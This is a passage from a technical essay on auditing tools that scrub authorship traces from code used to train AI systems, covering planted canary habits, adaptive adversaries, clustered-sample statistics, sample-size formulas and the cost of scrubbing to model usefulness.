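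If the adversary fails, either the scrubber erased the habit or the adversary missed it. To find out which, the auditor can scrub the same program with and without the habit, using the same random seed, and compare the results. If they are identical, the scrubber erased the habit from that program. If they differ consistently, a good adversary should have detected the difference, so this adversary's failure to recognize real authors is only weak evidence that the scrubber hides them.

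People rarely follow a habit every time, so the auditor should plant each test habit at several strengths, for instance in 5%, 20% and 50% of the places where it could occur. The weakest habit the adversary detects indicates how sensitive the test is. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study how models memorize private data. It adds 800 passages, each ending in an email address or phone number, to the training data at six frequencies, and holds out another 1,000 for comparison.

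Privacy researchers call such planted examples *canaries*. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, mixed 3,000 invented texts into a collection of company emails, kept 3,000 similar texts as controls, and fine-tuned a language model with 12 billion parameters on the mixture. For each text *c* they calculated how much the training had raised the model's probability for it:

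*s(c) = log P<sub>after</sub>(c) − log P<sub>before</sub>(c)*

If the planted texts score higher than the controls, the model has retained something about them. Unusual texts that still resembled writing gave a stronger signal than random strings of tokens, unless the researchers repeated each string 30 times. Planted coding habits should likewise resemble real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also used the fine-tuned model to generate 100,000 new emails and trained a second model on them. The second model still assigned higher probability to the planted texts than to the controls, and it detected them far better than counting pairs of tokens in the new emails did. An auditor could therefore train a model on the scrubbed copy and use it as another detector, since it may pick up traces too faint to see in single files.

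*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that adding more canaries can distort the measurement by greatly increasing memorization. Canaries that appear very late in training can also leave a stronger signal than those that appear earlier and much more often. The auditor should plant only a few habits at a time, scatter the altered programs randomly through the training order, and keep them out of the corpus the developer will actually use.

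The main limitation is that the auditor can plant only the habits they think of. An adversary that detects reordered sums might still miss a preference for recursion, so the planted habits should also cover data types, function length and the choice of algorithm. Planting a habit in half the authors' code also checks only the tests that compare people with one another. To check a test of aggregate leakage, the auditor would plant a habit throughout one copy of the corpus, leave another copy unchanged, train a model on each, and see whether the test distinguishes the models.

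### Adversaries that know the scrubber

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five methods for protecting the training data of image classifiers. Many earlier evaluations had used outdated attacks or attacks that ignored how the defence worked. When the researchers adapted the attack to each defence and aimed it at canaries that imitated the most exposed images, they found about ten times as much leakage. The ranking of the five methods also changed, including which one came first.

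For code, an adapted adversary has access to the scrubber. The auditor can run the scrubber on labelled programs from outside the corpus to produce as much training data as the adversary needs. The audit should also use different kinds of adversaries. A random forest trained on instruction counts, a language model fine-tuned on IR text and a classifier based on data flow would probably miss different things. Each should also be able to pool several files by the same author.

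Using many adversaries increases the risk of a false alarm. If the auditor tests 20 of them at the 5% level on code with no leakage, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to succeed, assuming their errors are independent. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the best adversary on one set of authors and report its accuracy on another.

### Retesting after a repair

Horlboge and colleagues lowered the forest's accuracy to 7.1% by repairing Tigress. They doubt that testing more classifiers would have changed their conclusions, because the existing ones all extract similar features. This argument is reasonable for their main finding that ordinary obfuscation fails, since two successful attacks are enough to establish it. It is less convincing for the repaired version. A fine-tuned language model would be an obvious choice for the retest because it doesn't depend on a fixed list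 of features.

The authors set aside for the final test can be used only once. If the final adversary finds a leak and the developer fixes it, that adversary and those authors have influenced the fix, so the next retest needs a new adversary and new authors. A developer who expects five rounds of repair should set aside five groups of authors at the start.

### Confidence intervals and sample size

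An accuracy of 7.1% in the 240-program test means 17 correct answers. If the 240 results were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would be

*A ± 1.96 √(A(1 − A)/N)*

or 3.8% to 10.3%. This excludes the chance rate of 3.3%, so a weak signal would seem fairly certain. But the results are not independent, because each of the 30 authors supplied eight programs, and a classifier that recognizes one program by an author is more likely to recognize the others. The 17 correct answers could come from 17 different authors. They could also come from two authors whose every program the classifier recognized, plus one lucky guess. Another group of 30 people might then contain no such authors, or several.

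Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

*D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of programs per author and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same author. Dividing the number of programs by *D* gives the number of independent programs that would be equally informative. The table applies this to the 240-program test. Its last column gives the number of programs needed to detect a rise from 3.3% to 4.3%, with eight programs per author.

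| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent independent programs | 95% interval for 7.1% | Programs needed to detect 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 3.8% to 10.3% | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 141 | 2.9% to 11.3% | 3,700 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 1.4% to 12.8% | 6,800 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 widens the interval enough to include the chance rate, and the true correlation may be higher. In the replication by Ali and colleagues, each group of 20 authors had 180 test programs. If these had been independent, the standard deviation of accuracy between groups would have been about 2.9 percentage points, but it was 7.6, which corresponds to a design effect of about 7. This estimate is very rough because there were only five groups, and the four groups of 100 authors showed no such extra variation.

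Adding authors is therefore usually better than adding programs by the same authors. Qiu found the same with maths problems. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

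Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that accounts for such clusters. On one reading-comprehension test, it was three times the ordinary standard error. With very few clusters, the corrected standard error can still be too small. Qiu suggests estimating *ρ* from earlier results and widening the interval to match. An auditor could get that estimate from a trial run on other authors.

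The usual interval also fails when there are few correct answers. If a classifier gets none of 30 programs right, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to 11%. For eight correct answers out of 240, exactly the chance rate, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 6.4%. An adversary that scores exactly at chance could therefore have a true accuracy of nearly twice the chance rate, even before allowing for repeated authors.

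The auditor can calculate in advance how many programs the test needs. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives this formula for a one-sided test:

*N ≥ [ (z<sub>1−α</sub> √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + z<sub>1−β</sub> √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ]<sup>2</sup>*

Here, *p<sub>0</sub>* is the chance rate and *p<sub>1</sub>* is the accuracy the auditor wants to detect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, *z<sub>1−α</sub>* is 1.645. With 80% *power*, meaning an 80% probability of detecting a leak of that size, *z<sub>1−β</sub>* is 0.842. If *p<sub>0</sub>* is 3.3% and *p<sub>1</sub>* is 4.3%, the formula gives about 2,200 independent programs, and a correction that NIST describes adds another 100. With 240 independent programs, the test has 80% power only if the true accuracy is at least about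 6.6%.

Comparing a scrubber before and after a repair takes fewer programs if the auditor uses the same ones both times. The standard error of the difference is then

*√(SE<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + SE<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2r SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub>)*

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of results. If the two standard errors are equal and *r* is 0.5, the variance is half what it would be with separate programs.

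### The cost to usefulness

Stronger scrubbing can remove technical content the system was meant to learn, so every repair needs a test of usefulness as well as leakage. Removing names and comments may do fairly little harm. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to eight billion parameters on 120,000 programming answers, which they altered in various ways. They replaced names with placeholders, deleted comments or spacing, swapped keywords for nonsense words and had a language model rewrite the code as pseudocode. Across 3,331 experiments, disrupting the code's structure generally did more harm than removing clues to its meaning, especially on maths and coding tasks, and pseudocode could be as effective as real code.

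But all these models had already learned from ordinary text and code, and such models also rely on names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that changing a program's names can change a model's conclusions about it, even though the program still does the same thing. A model trained only on renamed code could not rely on meaningful names, and might learn more slowly or learn to rely more on structure.

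The most useful evidence on IR comes from *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (2024), in which Cummins, Seeker and colleagues trained Code Llama, a model already trained on ordinary code, on another 546 billion tokens, mostly LLVM IR and assembly. The larger version became much better at predicting IR, but its success rate at writing Python functions on the first try fell from 36.0% to 31.1%.

The researchers also trained smaller versions for single tasks, with and without Code Llama as the starting point. The starting point hardly mattered for choosing compiler settings that make programs smaller. The improvement over the compiler's standard size-reducing setting was 4.94% with Code Llama and 4.79% without it. The starting point mattered a great deal for translating assembly back into IR, where 39.0% of the translations compiled back into assembly with Code Llama, compared with 8.8% without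 it. A system that never learns from human text or source code might therefore do well on some technical tasks and badly on others. The researchers describe no attempt to remove human traces from the IR, so the experiment doesn't measure how much scrubbing would reduce performance.

Usefulness tests should also run the code that a model produces. In *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation*, Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate the GCC compiler's IR into LLVM IR. On contest programs, 81% of LLM Compiler's translations compiled, but only 0.45% passed tests of what the program does. The researchers' own model, fine-tuned for this task, scored 73% and 63%. A comparison based only on whether the translations compiled would have ranked LLM Compiler higher.

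To measure directly how much scrubbing hurts model performance, the auditor would train models of the same size from random weights, one on ordinary IR and one on each scrubbed version. The test tasks should also be in IR, such as completing a function so that it passes its tests.

The developer should then compare scrubbers that leave the code equally useful. Aerni and colleagues found that a well-tuned standard method, which adds a little random noise during training, protected data better than all five specialized defences at similar usefulness. Elaborate scrubbers may likewise fail to improve on simple ones. An elaborate scrubber is worth using only if its output leaks less than a corpus produced by ordinary compilation and renaming, with enough of the most revealing programs removed to make the two corpora equally useful.

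### The strongest claim for each result

The claims in the table assume that the auditor has allowed for sampling error and tested each adversary on authors and tasks that were not in its training data.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The adversary misses a planted habit that is still present in the scrubbed code | The adversary is too weak for its other failures to count as evidence |
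| The scrubber erases a planted habit from every test program | The scrubber removes that habit from programs like these |
| An authorship classifier beats chance only while a toolchain artefact remains | The tools revealed the author; coding style may or may not have survived |
| An authorship classifier beats chance after the auditor has removed the known artefacts | The code contains identity leakage, at least enough for that accuracy |
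| A group predictor beats chance | The code reveals the group, or something that goes with it, such as the type of project |
| A classifier separates human code from a contrast corpus | The two corpora differ; the difference concerns people only if the auditor has ruled out the generator's quirks |
| A probe of the trained model beats its controls | The model represents the trait |
| Changing that representation also changes the model's predictions of human choices in the expected way | The system contains a human model, at least for that trait |
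| The adversaries that guided the repair fall to chance | The repair defeats those adversaries |
| New adversaries detect weak planted habits but can't identify real authors | For code like this, their accuracy is probably below the upper end of the confidence interval |
| Every test, including those of the trained model, finds nothing | Any leakage is probably too weak or too unlike the planted signals for these tests to detect |
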